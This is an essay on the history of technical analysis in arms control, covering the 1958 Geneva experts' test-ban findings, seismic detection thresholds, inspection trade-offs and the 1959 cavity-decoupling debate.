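# How technical analysis has unblocked or stalled arms-control agreements, and what that suggests for AI-assisted talks on AI

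## What technical analysis can do in an arms negotiation

In arms control, rival states agree to limit the weapons they build, test or deploy. Scientists have been involved since 1946, when the United Nations set up a commission on the control of atomic energy. Governments ask them whether an outsider could detect a violation, how a party might hide one, and what the weapons would do if used. Their answers have sometimes helped governments reach an agreement and sometimes given a government its reason to refuse one.

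The nuclear test ban is a well-known case in which technical agreement came long before a treaty. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Herbert Scoville recounts how Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 and agreed in less than eight weeks on a worldwide system that could police a ban. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower (1958) welcomed their result in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*. He added that progress would depend on the ability to set up effective controls, which was all the experts had dealt with, and on the willingness of countries to accept them. States did not sign a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

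### Detection, identification and false alarms

Verification means checking whether a party is keeping an agreement. A state can do some of this from outside the other party's territory with its own satellites, radars and seismometers, which diplomats call national technical means. Other methods need the watched state's help. That state may declare what it owns, let instruments run on its soil, or allow on-site inspection, in which foreign inspectors visit a place or the scene of an event.

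The US National Academies' 2012 report *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* divides the monitoring of nuclear tests into detection (concluding that something happened), location, and identification (telling an explosion from other possible sources of the signal). Underground tests are much harder to identify than to detect, because earthquakes also shake the ground. Analysts may have a clear recording of a small tremor and still not know whether their government should protest.

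A monitoring system's detection threshold is the smallest violation it can reliably detect, and lowering it also picks up more events that are not violations. *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1962) reports estimates of this effect that US and British specialists made in March 1962. The West's own stations could then detect events in the Soviet Union down to about magnitude 4.75, which meant some 125 shallow events a year. The international network under discussion would have detected events down to magnitude 3.75, or about 1,000 a year. Because one unit of magnitude is a tenfold difference in the amplitude of the ground signal, the network would have picked up signals a tenth the size, but its staff would have had eight times as many events to explain, nearly all of them earthquakes.

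A hypothetical example shows how the number of earthquakes affects the reliability of an alarm. Suppose a state carries out one secret test a year, and monitors recognise nine in ten tests but mistake one in a hundred earthquakes for a test. With 125 earthquakes a year, they raise 1.25 false alarms on average, and any given alarm has about a 42 per cent chance of being real. With 1,000 earthquakes, they raise ten false alarms on average, and the chance drops to about 8 per cent. In practice it would drop further, since small events are harder to identify than large ones.

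Analysts can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before they call an event suspicious, but they will then miss more real violations. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, described this tradeoff in 1988 for a treaty that caps explosions at 150 kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT). Because measurements vary around the true yield, about half of the readings will be above the limit if a state fires every test at exactly 150 kilotons. A rule that ignores readings under 200 would spare that state many false accusations, but it would also miss many violations by a state that tested at 180.

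Seismology can help estimate the chance of detecting a test-ban violation, but it cannot settle how high that chance must be. The Office of Technology Assessment compared a test ban to a treaty requiring each party to stay on its own side of a frozen river. How thin the ice must be to stop someone crossing depends on the depth of the water, which represents the penalty for being caught, and on what there is to gain on the far bank, which represents the military value of cheating. People with different views of the rival will judge both differently, so the Office held that nobody can call a treaty "verifiable" in a purely technical sense. It also found that the official US standard for adequate accuracy had shifted, apparently according to how attractive a particular monitoring system looked at the time.

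### Facts, access and interests

*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual explanation that the United States and the Soviet Union settled for a partial test ban in 1963 because they could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. This is true but incomplete, because that disagreement could have had several causes. The two sides may have disagreed about how many tremors would remain unidentified, one side may have feared that inspectors would spy, or one may have wanted to keep testing and used the number as a pretext.

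A dispute over facts is an obstacle that would disappear if both sides believed the same thing about the world, so more or better analysis is the direct remedy. The signs of such a dispute are that each government's private estimates match its public ones, its own specialists are often divided, and positions change when new data arrive. In the 1980s, American seismologists disagreed about how well a seismic network inside the Soviet Union would perform, partly because they had so few recordings from Soviet geology. The Office of Technology Assessment expected many of those disagreements to end once a real network had run for some time.

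Parties may agree entirely on what an inspection would achieve but still dispute access because it would also expose secrets. Which inspections a party refuses can help identify this kind of dispute. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, report that almost every weapons inspection Iraq obstructed between the 1991 Gulf War and the 2003 invasion involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the security service that guarded him. The United States was encouraging attempts to overthrow him at the time. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, even though some intelligence analysts pointed out that Iraq might be protecting Saddam's security. The officials' mistake contributed to the war.

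A conflict of interests, in which at least one side prefers no agreement, remains even after questions of fact and access are settled. The plainest evidence of one is a government's own account of what it wants. In 1986 the Reagan administration listed better verification among its conditions for a comprehensive test ban, but also said that some testing would be necessary for as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons for deterrence, a position that even a perfect seismic network would not have changed. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American institute deeply sceptical of arms control, thinks such conflicts are normal and mocks the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their aims. Alex Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, is less sweeping but also puts politics first. He doubts that even the false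 warnings of attack during the Cold War did much to make governments more open to talks, and he cannot see where momentum for new talks would come from.

Most negotiations mix these obstacles, and governments have reason to disguise them. A ministry that wants to keep testing loses less sympathy by saying that the instruments are not good enough yet than by admitting its aim. It helps to check whether the ministry said in advance what evidence would satisfy it and kept to that standard once the evidence came.

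### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman ask why states arm when an arms race usually leaves both sides with roughly the military balance they could have negotiated without the expense. They argue that states fail to agree because monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but can be dangerous if it reveals so much that it weakens the state being monitored. Fear of cheating does not explain the failure, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side monitor it.

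If access is measured on a scale from 0 to 100, catching a violation reliably might take 60 units, while the watched state might tolerate only 40 before it fears for its own security. No level of access meets both requirements, so there is no deal, even though both states would gain from one. If an engineer then builds a tool that gives the same assurance with 30 units, any level between 30 and 40 meets both requirements, and a deal becomes possible. A tool that reduced the need only to 45 would not make a deal possible, because 45 is still more than the watched state will tolerate.

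The formal model shows where the first requirement comes from. One state can try to arm in secret at a cost *k*, with a chance *λ* of succeeding in any one period. The other state monitors it, and has a probability *τ* of catching an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a deal deters cheating if

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *S* is the surplus that the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or war, and *G* is how much better off the cheat is with its new weapons than it would be if caught and punished. The left side is what the cheat stands to lose, weighted by the chance that the cheating is discovered, and the right side is what it stands to gain. With invented values of *λ* = 0.2, *k* = 0.6, *G* = 18 and *S* = 5, the monitors must catch an attempt half of the time. If the surplus doubles to 10, one time in eight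 is enough. As with the frozen river, the monitoring that a treaty needs therefore depends partly on how much the parties value the treaty.

The second requirement limits how much inspectors can be allowed to see. Inspectors who visit a base to look for banned missiles also learn how to attack the base. If the inspecting state would gain more from exploiting that knowledge than from honouring the deal, the other state cannot safely let it in. How strict the limit is depends on what other secrets lie near the thing being inspected. Inspecting a civilian enrichment plant in a country with a free press reveals little else, while inspections of a military workshop in a closed state may reveal a great deal. False alarms make the problem harder, as Coe and Vaynman note, because a state that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply.

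Some weapons escape the trade-off because outsiders can observe them without the owner's cooperation. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, where spies could see it. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors, since a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Britain refused inspections because, according to its cabinet papers, its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and inspectors would have revealed this to other countries.

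The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty comes closest to a case in which a new technical tool made agreement possible. Satellites could lose track of the missiles' mobile launchers, so each side needed inspectors. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later narrowed its demand to one production plant and devised a sensor for the plant's exit that could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing details of permitted ones.

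The model is useful, but it leaves out disputes over facts. It assumes that both states know everything except whether the other is secretly arming, which means they agree on how well the monitoring works. Governments that argued about seismology did not agree on that, and settling such disputes is a large part of what scientists do in a negotiation.

I am more wary of what the model implies about interests. Coe and Vaynman prove that without the trade-off a deal always exists, however tempting it is to cheat. They treat domestic opposition as largely a by-product of the trade-off, with hawks objecting because no acceptable inspection could reassure them. The proof assumes that a state can compensate its rival for restraint, and that the rival values weapons only for the leverage they bring. These assumptions fit the American position of 1986 poorly, since the administration wanted tests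 for the sake of its own arsenal.

### Judging cause from a few cases

When a treaty follows a technical finding, the finding may have made the difference, or the governments may have already decided to agree and wanted a respectable justification. Nobody can rerun the negotiation without the finding to check. Scientists have advised on most nuclear negotiations, so their involvement in the successful ones is weak evidence that their advice helped unless we also know how often equally good work preceded a failure. That is hard to establish because failed negotiations are less well known and leave no treaty to study.

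*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 arms-control agreements from 0 to 100 for the strength of their verification. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but there were large exceptions. The 1991 START treaty on long-range nuclear arms scored 58.69, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored only 18.82. Wan and colleagues conclude that the politics of each negotiation explains the exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. That is plausible, but their data include only agreements that states concluded, so they cannot show how many others failed because there was no way to verify them.

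Comparing a failure with a later success on the same subject is a better method, and Coe and Vaynman do it twice. They compare the failed 1964 proposal to freeze missile numbers with the SALT I agreement of 1972, and attribute the difference to satellites. They also compare the two rounds of talks on intermediate-range missiles. But monitoring was not the only thing that changed in each pair. A freeze in 1964 would have locked the Soviet Union into a numerical disadvantage. Between the two rounds of missile talks, the Soviet leadership decided that its generals were resisting inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by political change inside a state, such as a new leader or social unrest, can also make arms control possible.

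Coe and Vaynman also observe that the arms races they examine account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That makes the cases important, but it does not show what share of failed negotiations the trade-off explains, because one enormous arms race can account for most of the spending and still be a single case. Better evidence tends to come from individual cases in which an internal paper stated a government's objection before the analysis existed, and the government changed its position soon after the analysis arrived, with no new leader or shift in the military balance to explain the change.

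## The 1958 Conference of Experts and its agreed findings

By 1957 the United States and the Soviet Union had argued for a decade about whether controls or a ban should come first. Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, traces to 1946 the American position that an arms agreement without adequate controls was worthless. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first and, according to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, claimed that inspections without a prior treaty would help American spies. Fallout had alarmed the public, and a halt to testing looked like a manageable first step. The United States suggested that scientists from both sides work out how to police a halt. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, called this a delaying tactic and said that experts could not solve a political problem.

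He changed his mind in the spring of 1958. On 31 March the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the others to follow. The United States was about to start its own series and needed a reply. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966), a history based on the negotiating records and interviews with many participants, describes that reply as mainly an exercise in public relations. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, apparently drafted a letter on 8 April that repeated the offer of technical talks, and thought Moscow extremely unlikely to accept. In a second letter, on 28 April, the United States called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The State Department sent it without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic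 Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme.

Khrushchev accepted the talks on 9 May. Nobody in Washington had decided what the United States would do if they succeeded, and the two governments never settled whether an agreed report would oblige them to stop testing. Moscow insisted that it would, and Washington denied it.

### Divided advice in Washington

In January 1958 the White House asked a panel under Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist, to study what a test ban would do to each side's weapons programme and how well outsiders could detect cheating. Its members worked on nuclear weapons or on detecting foreign tests, and none was a seismologist. According to Richards and Zavales, the panel concluded that 24 stations in the Soviet Union, with mobile inspection teams, could detect underground explosions down to one or two kilotons. The report gave equal space to the military balance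 and to detection, but the National Security Council discussed the first for about forty minutes and the second for about five.

President Eisenhower's science advisers then recommended that he finish the planned tests and stop. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department believed that a test ban on its own would endanger American security, and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence wanted to keep testing. Scientists outside the government also disagreed about how large the monitoring network needed to be. One told a Senate subcommittee that ten stations in the Soviet Union would be enough, while the seismologist Frank Press said that even a hundred might miss some explosions of two kilotons or more. Jacobson and Stein attribute much of this disagreement to the administration's failure to set the smallest explosion that the system had to detect.

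The American members of the Western delegation reflected these divisions. The delegation's chairman, James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories, was considered neutral, Robert Bacher leaned towards a ban, and Lawrence, who fell ill and went home partway through, opposed one. The chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission had first proposed Teller but withdrew the name when others objected. The State Department sent only junior advisers, while the Soviet delegation, under the geophysicist Yevgeni Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin. Tsarapkin never spoke in the formal sessions, but the participants thought he did much to determine the Eastern position.

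Dulles told the American experts to treat their work as "a purely scientific technical job" and expected them to need no political guidance. He also said they might judge a system "good enough" if it gave, for example, a 75 per cent chance of catching a cheat. Deciding what chance is good enough is a political judgement, for the reasons given in the Office of Technology Assessment's comparison with the frozen river, but Dulles left it to physicists. One of the few political instructions the experts received was to make sure that the network covered China. Because the United States did not recognise the Chinese government, they had to ask for a "worldwide" system without naming China.

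### What each detection method could catch

The conference opened on 1 July 1958 with two days of argument over whether its purpose was to prepare a ban. The Soviet delegation asked for a day's pause, evidently to consult Moscow, and then accepted a technical agenda. Scoville, who advised the Western delegation, summarised what the experts concluded about the four main methods.

| Method | What it could catch | Main weakness |
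|---|---|---|
| Sound waves in air and water | One kiloton in the air, up to an altitude of 30 to 50 km; small explosions in the ocean from as far as 10,000 km | Meteors, volcanoes and undersea disturbances can produce similar signals; useless for underground tests |
| Radioactive debris | One kiloton in the air up to an altitude of 10 km, with ground posts 2,000 to 3,000 km apart | Ground posts need 5 to 20 days to collect it; deep underground tests release none |
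| Radio signals | Explosions on or above the ground, at long range | Hard to tell from lightning beyond about 1,000 km |
| Seismic waves | Most underground explosions of five kilotons; one kiloton only in unusually good conditions | Earthquakes |

For explosions at higher altitudes the experts discussed satellites and other methods but recommended none, because neither side offered any experimental data.

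New data settled the argument over sound waves almost at once. The Soviet experts had calculated long detection ranges from theory. Overnight, three Western scientists analysed more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the ranges were much shorter in practice. After some discussion, the Soviet side accepted the Western text with minor changes, as one would expect in a dispute over facts.

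The dispute over how to collect radioactive debris lasted for weeks. Debris is the only conclusive proof that an explosion was nuclear, and aircraft can collect a sample within two to five days. The Soviet experts argued that ground posts were sufficient but never produced data to support this. Scoville thought they resisted sampling flights because they feared aerial spying. The compromise allowed sampling flights over a country's territory in that country's own aircraft, on routes fixed in advance and with foreign observers on board. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this design kept most of the assurance and reduced the exposure to a level the Soviet Union would tolerate. The dispute was about access, although it had looked technical, and the compromise was the only text that the Western scientists sent to Washington for approval.

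Neither side disclosed how well its own detection network worked. Fedorov once tried to show how strong the Soviet network was by announcing that it had detected 32 American explosions in the Pacific that summer, when the United States had admitted to 14. The Americans had attempted 32, but two had failed, so the Western scientists concluded that his figure had come from another source, possibly ships listening to American radio traffic.

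### Earthquakes and the Rainier test

Underground tests were the hardest problem because they could be detected from a distance only by their seismic waves. To tell an explosion from an earthquake, the experts in 1958 relied only on the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the first wave should push the ground upward at every station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, pushing the ground in some directions and pulling it in others, so some stations should record a downward movement first.

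A single clear downward first movement is enough to identify an event as an earthquake. Upward movements at every station do not prove an explosion, because the stations may all lie in directions where an earthquake pushed. The experts therefore wanted clear readings from at least five stations. As a rough illustration, if each station independently had an even chance of lying in a "push" direction, all five would record a push from an earthquake about once in 32 times. Weak signals are harder to classify because background noise can hide the first movement. Any event that the method cannot identify as an earthquake remains a possible explosion.

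The experts had to estimate how often this would work using data from one nuclear explosion. The United States had fired Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton device, under the Nevada desert on 19 September 1957 to find out whether some weapons could be tested without fallout. The organisers had prepared the test quickly and with few instruments. Many stations within about 1,000 kilometres recorded it, but only two stations further away did. The most distant was in Alaska, about 3,700 kilometres from the site. Its recording for that day shows many other signals of similar size, so analysts might not have picked out Rainier without knowing when to look. The evidence on inspection was equally limited. Investigators who knew exactly where the explosion had taken place still needed more than two months to find radioactive material underground.

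The Rainier test showed that distant instruments could record a small underground explosion. But a single explosion could not show how signal strength changes with yield or how much it depends on the surrounding rock. The Soviet experts wanted to estimate these effects from theory and data from chemical explosions, but the Americans distrusted both sources.

Accounts differ on how this argument ended. Scoville thought that the Rainier data had convinced the Soviet experts, who then accepted the Western conclusions. Jacobson and Stein call the result a compromise, with an agreed text considerably more optimistic than the original American presentation but still consistent with the Rainier data. Their account is more reliable on this point because they compared the presentation with the final report. It also suggests that a single data point did little to constrain the estimates, since both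 the cautious and the optimistic ones fitted it.

### How the experts settled on the numbers

Fedorov proposed a network of 100 to 110 control posts, apparently spaced according to the range of sound waves, and counted on existing seismic stations to help identify underground tests. The Western experts objected that a cheating state could switch a few wires at its own stations so that upward movements were recorded as downward ones, making an explosion look like an earthquake. They estimated that Fedorov's network alone would identify 5 per cent of one-kiloton underground explosions, 50 per cent of five-kiloton explosions and 90 per cent of twenty-kiloton explosions.

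The American physicists Harold Brown and Richard Latter calculated that the network would need about 650 posts to identify 90 per cent of one-kiloton explosions from first movements at five stations. Fedorov made clear that the Soviet Union would not accept so many.

On 5 August William Penney, a British delegate, presented a third design, which kept the American method but raised the threshold to about five kilotons. It had 160 to 170 posts on land, about 1,000 kilometres apart in earthquake zones and further apart elsewhere, and about ten ships. The network would identify as natural about 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, but only a small percentage of those equivalent to one kiloton.

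Scoville recalled that the Soviet design for a five-kiloton threshold had 130 posts, and that the Soviet side accepted the Western figure shortly before the conference ended. The resulting plan, later known as the Geneva system, called for 170 to 180 posts on land and at sea. Between 15 and 20 of them would be on Soviet soil, each with 30 or more staff. The plan became the fixed basis for three years of negotiation.

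Once the experts had chosen a threshold and a rule for identification, they could largely calculate the number of posts, but they could not determine by measurement which threshold to choose. Fisk knew this and tried hard to find out whether Washington considered Penney's system an acceptable risk, but he received no answer. He also proposed a report that would list all three systems with their strengths and limits and leave the choice to governments, but Fedorov would agree only to a report with one system. The scientists thus made a decision they had no political authority to make, and many of the Western ones seem to have realised only late in the conference that diplomats would treat the result as a commitment.

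The report's best-known figure is its estimate that each year between 20 and 100 earthquakes on the continents would be impossible to tell from underground explosions of about five kilotons. Richards and Zavales identify 20 as the Soviet estimate and 100 as the American one, so the range reflects a disagreement between the two sides rather than a scientific margin of error. If these were the 10 percent of such earthquakes that the monitoring network could not identify, the Soviet side was assuming a total of about 200 a year and the American side about 1,000.

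One possible reason for the gap is that the two sides disagreed about how strongly a five-kiloton explosion shakes the ground. If its signal is weaker, more earthquakes produce signals of similar strength. In the 1962 estimates, the number of events rises eightfold for each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a fivefold difference in that number corresponds to only about three-quarters of a unit. One test could not rule out an error of that size, and the two sides also measured magnitude on different scales.

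None of this shows that either side was arguing in bad faith. Scoville pointed out that the Soviet experts had pressed for a system sensitive to one kiloton, while the West had suggested five. A government planning secret tests would have welcomed the higher threshold, so he concluded that Moscow had no such plans. This is reasonable evidence, but weaker than he suggested, because the Soviet scientists also claimed that detection was easy. If it was, they could ask for high sensitivity without expecting to have to accept hundreds of foreign-staffed posts.

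### What the report left open

The experts said very little about deliberate concealment. Bethe presented a paper arguing that testers could not weaken an underground explosion's seismic signal by changing how they fired it, a technique called decoupling. Other Americans described ways to shield an explosion or make it harder to identify, but the report mentioned these only briefly. Within months, new tests and new theory had undermined both Bethe's conclusion and the seismic estimates.

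The report gave each post a staff of about thirty but did not settle their nationalities. Fedorov suggested one or two controllers from the other side at each post. The Western scientists refused to discuss this because they considered it political, although they had been less strict about excluding political questions when they discussed the threshold.

Inspection was even less settled. The Western experts had wanted any unexplained signal above a given size to trigger a visit automatically. The Soviet side wanted the control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member, according to Richards and Zavales. The agreed text says that the control organisation "can send an inspection group" to an event it cannot identify. A Western reader could take this to mean that every such event would lead to an inspection, while a Soviet reader could take it as allowing the organisation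 to decline. Under either reading, it was unclear who would decide, or how many visits a country had to accept in a year.

Each inspection would also take a lot of work, because seismic data could only narrow the search to an area of 40 to 80 square miles. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* (1958), the journalist Earl Voss noted that this was about the size of San Francisco or Baltimore. Inspectors would look for recent tunnels or unusual traffic, and might have to drill hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. The scientists had agreed that inspections were necessary but left the terms to diplomats. Scoville considered this agreement on the need for inspections perhaps the most important Soviet concession.

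### Eisenhower's offer of 22 August

As the talks neared their end, the State Department's *Proposed Policy on Nuclear Tests* urged early decisions on testing, and Fisk agreed. The department wanted to propose negotiations, partly to avoid another propaganda defeat. The president's science adviser wanted to build on the agreement, and the Central Intelligence Agency favoured anything that might open up Soviet society. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department still opposed a separate test ban. France, which was preparing its own bomb, also objected, but Washington largely ignored its objection.

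The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower offered to negotiate a treaty based on the experts' report, starting on 31 October. The United States would stop testing for one year from that date unless the Soviet Union resumed. It might then extend the halt a year at a time if the inspection system was working and other arms-control talks were making progress. The one-year limit was a concession to opponents of a halt. Britain made a similar offer, and Khrushchev criticised the conditions but accepted the date. All three countries tested heavily in the weeks before it.

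The report removed one argument for delay. American officials had said for years that the main obstacle to disarmament was the lack of agreed controls, and once Soviet scientists had signed a control plan, it was hard for Washington to refuse to negotiate. The report had this effect partly because the administration had offered talks without expecting to have to act on the result. But there is little sign that the findings changed anyone's view of whether a ban was desirable. Eisenhower's science advisers had recommended a halt in April, before the conference, and the agencies that opposed a separate ban in April still opposed it in August.

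### The Surprise Attack Conference

On 2 July, the day after the experts first met, Khrushchev proposed a similar meeting on ways to guard against surprise attack, and the United States agreed at the end of the month. Experts from ten countries gathered in Geneva on 10 November. They adjourned on 18 December without an agreed report and never resumed.

Jacobson and Stein write that the two governments were "hopelessly at odds" over what kind of meeting the surprise-attack conference was. The Western delegations came to study which weapons and forces could deliver a surprise attack and how observers might watch them. The Soviet side wanted to discuss inspection together with troop cuts in Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in Germany. The July conference had begun with a similar quarrel, but the Soviet delegation gave way within days.

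The most likely reason for the difference is what each side stood to gain from a purely technical result. Moscow wanted a test ban, and a finding that inspectors could police one brought a ban closer. A finding about how to watch bombers and missiles would have served the Western aim of seeing more of the Soviet Union, but it would not have brought Moscow closer to the limits in Germany it had sought since at least December 1957.

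Surprise attack was also much harder to turn into a technical question. A nuclear test is a physical event whose signals often cross borders, so experts could ask how large an explosion had to be for a given network to detect it. Preparations for a surprise attack can look like an ordinary exercise, and in 1958 observers would have needed access to airfields and missile sites to notice them in time. The Soviet Union had taken weeks to accept foreign observers on its sampling aircraft, and access to its bases would have exposed far more.

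## How new data and hidden-test scenarios stalled a full test ban, 1959–1963

The diplomats who began drafting a test-ban treaty in Geneva on 31 October 1958 relied on seismic estimates based on a single underground explosion, Rainier. That same month, the United States had set off several more underground explosions in Nevada, in a series called Hardtack II. By the end of December, US officials knew the new recordings did not fit the estimates.

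### Weaker signals and more earthquakes

Only two of the eight underground shots in the series, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19, gave seismologists enough data to judge the Geneva system. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* (1958) records what senior officials learned about the results on 30 December. The peak signal was about 60 per cent of what the Rainier test had led everyone to expect. The first movement of the ground, which the experts had relied on to tell explosions from earthquakes, was also fainter than expected at stations more than 2,000 kilometres away. James Fisk, who had led the Western experts that summer, said that detection had hardly suffered and that the main loss was in identification. A group of seismologists had concluded that the experts' statements about 5-kiloton explosions applied more nearly to explosions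 of about 20 kilotons.

Part of the trouble was the estimate of Rainier's magnitude. Richards and Zavales explain that seismologists had put it at 4.25, based on seven nearby stations whose readings now looked abnormally large. They lowered the estimate to 4.06. Both estimates had a margin of error of 0.4, about twice the correction.

Estimates of what this meant for the number of suspicious earthquakes varied widely. On 5 January 1959 James Wadsworth, the chief American delegate, told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that earthquakes as strong as a given explosion might be ten to fifteen times as common as the experts had thought. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, soon told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions, compared with the experts' estimate of 20 to 100. The National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*,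 a later history, describes a much smaller change, a rough doubling of the lowest yield at which the system could identify an event.

The weaker signal explains little of the jump in earthquake numbers. A signal at 60 per cent of the expected strength is about 0.22 of a magnitude unit smaller. Estimates from 1962 imply that the number of earthquakes rises seven- or eightfold with each unit drop in magnitude, so the count goes up by a factor of about 1.5 or 1.6, not ten or fifteen. Most of the increase must have come from new, shaky assumptions about how often small earthquakes happen. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist who took part in the later technical talks, told Congress in 1960 that good counts of small earthquakes existed only for California and New Zealand. In testimony that Jacobson and Stein quote, he said that extending those counts to the Soviet Union introduced far more uncertainty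 than Hardtack II had, and that Americans had probably overemphasised the new data.

### How Washington and Moscow took the news

The officials who met on 30 December feared that the press would get the story first. They agreed to brief the Soviet delegation on Monday 5 January and inform the public the next day. But the White House issued a statement by the president's science advisers that Monday. It was based on the seismologists' conclusion that the 1958 findings on underground tests needed substantial revision.

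Wadsworth had predicted that the Soviet delegation would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data. Instead, Soviet negotiators refused to discuss the recordings, saying that the Americans had not used the seismometers specified in 1958. The Americans replied that their instruments had outperformed the specified ones in trials with small chemical explosions.

Within weeks, each agency in Washington had interpreted the data to suit its own policy. Bromley Smith's *Note From Smith to Gray* (1959) summarised their positions for a meeting on 26 January. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted to ban only atmospheric tests. The Defense Department would accept a ban on underground tests only above about 20 kilotons, the level it thought the Geneva system could police. Christian Herter, the under secretary of state, wanted more underground explosions for research, conducted jointly with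 the Soviet Union. He suggested that Moscow could supply the nuclear devices itself if it suspected a cover for weapons development. He also conceded that world opinion tended to see the new data as an American attempt to avoid a treaty.

James Killian, the president's science adviser, asked a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner whether the system could be repaired. In March 1959 the panel reported that it could. Each control post could use 100 seismometers instead of 10, which would make the first movement easier to read through the background noise. Unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake zones could then identify 98 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton. Neil McElroy, the defense secretary, had already objected to the panel's first draft because its estimates came largely from theory and might be as unreliable as those of 1958. His concern was reasonable, and the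 proposal was also politically difficult because it would put many more foreign instruments on Soviet soil.

The panel's most lasting effect was on seismology. The US government spent about $0.7 million a year on the subject before 1960. The panel asked for about $18 million a year, and the government provided it through Project Vela.

### Hiding an explosion in a large cavity

While officials were still arguing about Hardtack II, Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, proposed a way to hide a test, known as decoupling. Hans Bethe had told the 1958 conference that decoupling would not work, but Latter calculated that it could weaken the seismic signal by a factor of up to 300.

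When a device explodes in a tightly packed hole, it melts and crushes the surrounding rock and permanently deforms the rock beyond that. This outward push sends strong waves through the ground. If the same device explodes in the middle of a large cavity, the hot gas spreads through the whole space and puts much less pressure on the walls. If the pressure is low enough, the rock flexes and springs back instead of breaking. Most of the energy stays in the cavity as heat.

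The pressure depends on the energy released per cubic metre, so the cavity's volume must grow in proportion to the yield and its radius in proportion to the yield's cube root. A common estimate, probably too low, is that one kiloton in granite needs a radius of 20 metres. Five kilotons would then need a radius of about 34 metres, which makes the hole as tall as a 20-storey building. The builders would have to remove about 170,000 cubic metres of rock without anyone noticing.

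Estimates of the weakening effect differed widely until the United States measured it with a nuclear explosion. The Berkner panel thought a factor of ten more likely than 300. Project Cowboy, a series of small chemical explosions in a salt mine, supported the theory but gave a factor below 300. Chemical explosives were too bulky to settle the matter at larger yields. According to a State Department paper, 5 kilotons of the explosive alone would fill a sphere 60 to 75 feet across. In 1964 the United States exploded a nuclear device called Salmon in a salt dome in Mississippi, and two years later it fired a much smaller one, Sterling, in the cavity left by Salmon. The cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70.

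At that factor of 70, a 5-kiloton test would look like one of about 70 tons, assuming the signal is proportional to the yield. It would look like 17 tons with Latter's factor of 300, and like 500 tons with the Berkner panel's factor of ten. Even 500 tons was a tenth of what the Geneva system was designed to identify. So the size of the factor mattered less than whether a country could build the cavity and keep it secret.

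Muffling a nuclear test in a large cavity is much harder than the theory suggests. Salt is the only practical material for strongly decoupled tests of more than a few kilotons. Engineers can hollow it out by dissolving it with water and pumping out the brine, but no country is known to have fired a nuclear device in a cavity made this way. Air-filled cavities large enough for significant tests are stable in salt only between about 200 metres and, at most, 900 to 1,300 metres down. Regions with thick salt also tend to have few earthquakes and to carry seismic waves well, so even a weak signal stands out there. A state could reuse the cavity left by an earlier explosion, but that explosion must have been at least 20 times larger than the hidden one. For a fully decoupled 5-kiloton test, that means a blast of at least 100 kilotons, which the rest of the world would have recorded. In hard rock,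 cracks and uneven stresses make it difficult to keep radioactive gas from escaping.

Under Vela, the Americans planned their own cavity for a decoupled shot of only 100 tons, expecting it to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 they had spent more than that without starting to build it, even though they had no need for secrecy. According to Pierce Corden's review, the National Academies' 2012 report concluded that a country cheating with a cavity would have to stay below one kiloton to keep the chance of detection by open monitoring networks under 10 per cent. Concern about decoupling nevertheless outlasted the negotiations, and US officials accused China of using it as recently as 2026.

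Negotiators in 1959 had none of these measurements. Latter showed by calculation alone that a large hidden test might be possible, but it took years of experiments to establish the practical limits. A government that insisted on protection against every evasion scenario could therefore refuse a treaty for a long time without making up objections.

### Technical Working Group 2

In the summer of 1959, a first technical working group agreed on how satellites could help detect tests in space. That autumn, Tsarapkin proposed a second group to examine the American seismic data. This group, Technical Working Group 2, met in Geneva until 18 December but failed to reach agreement.

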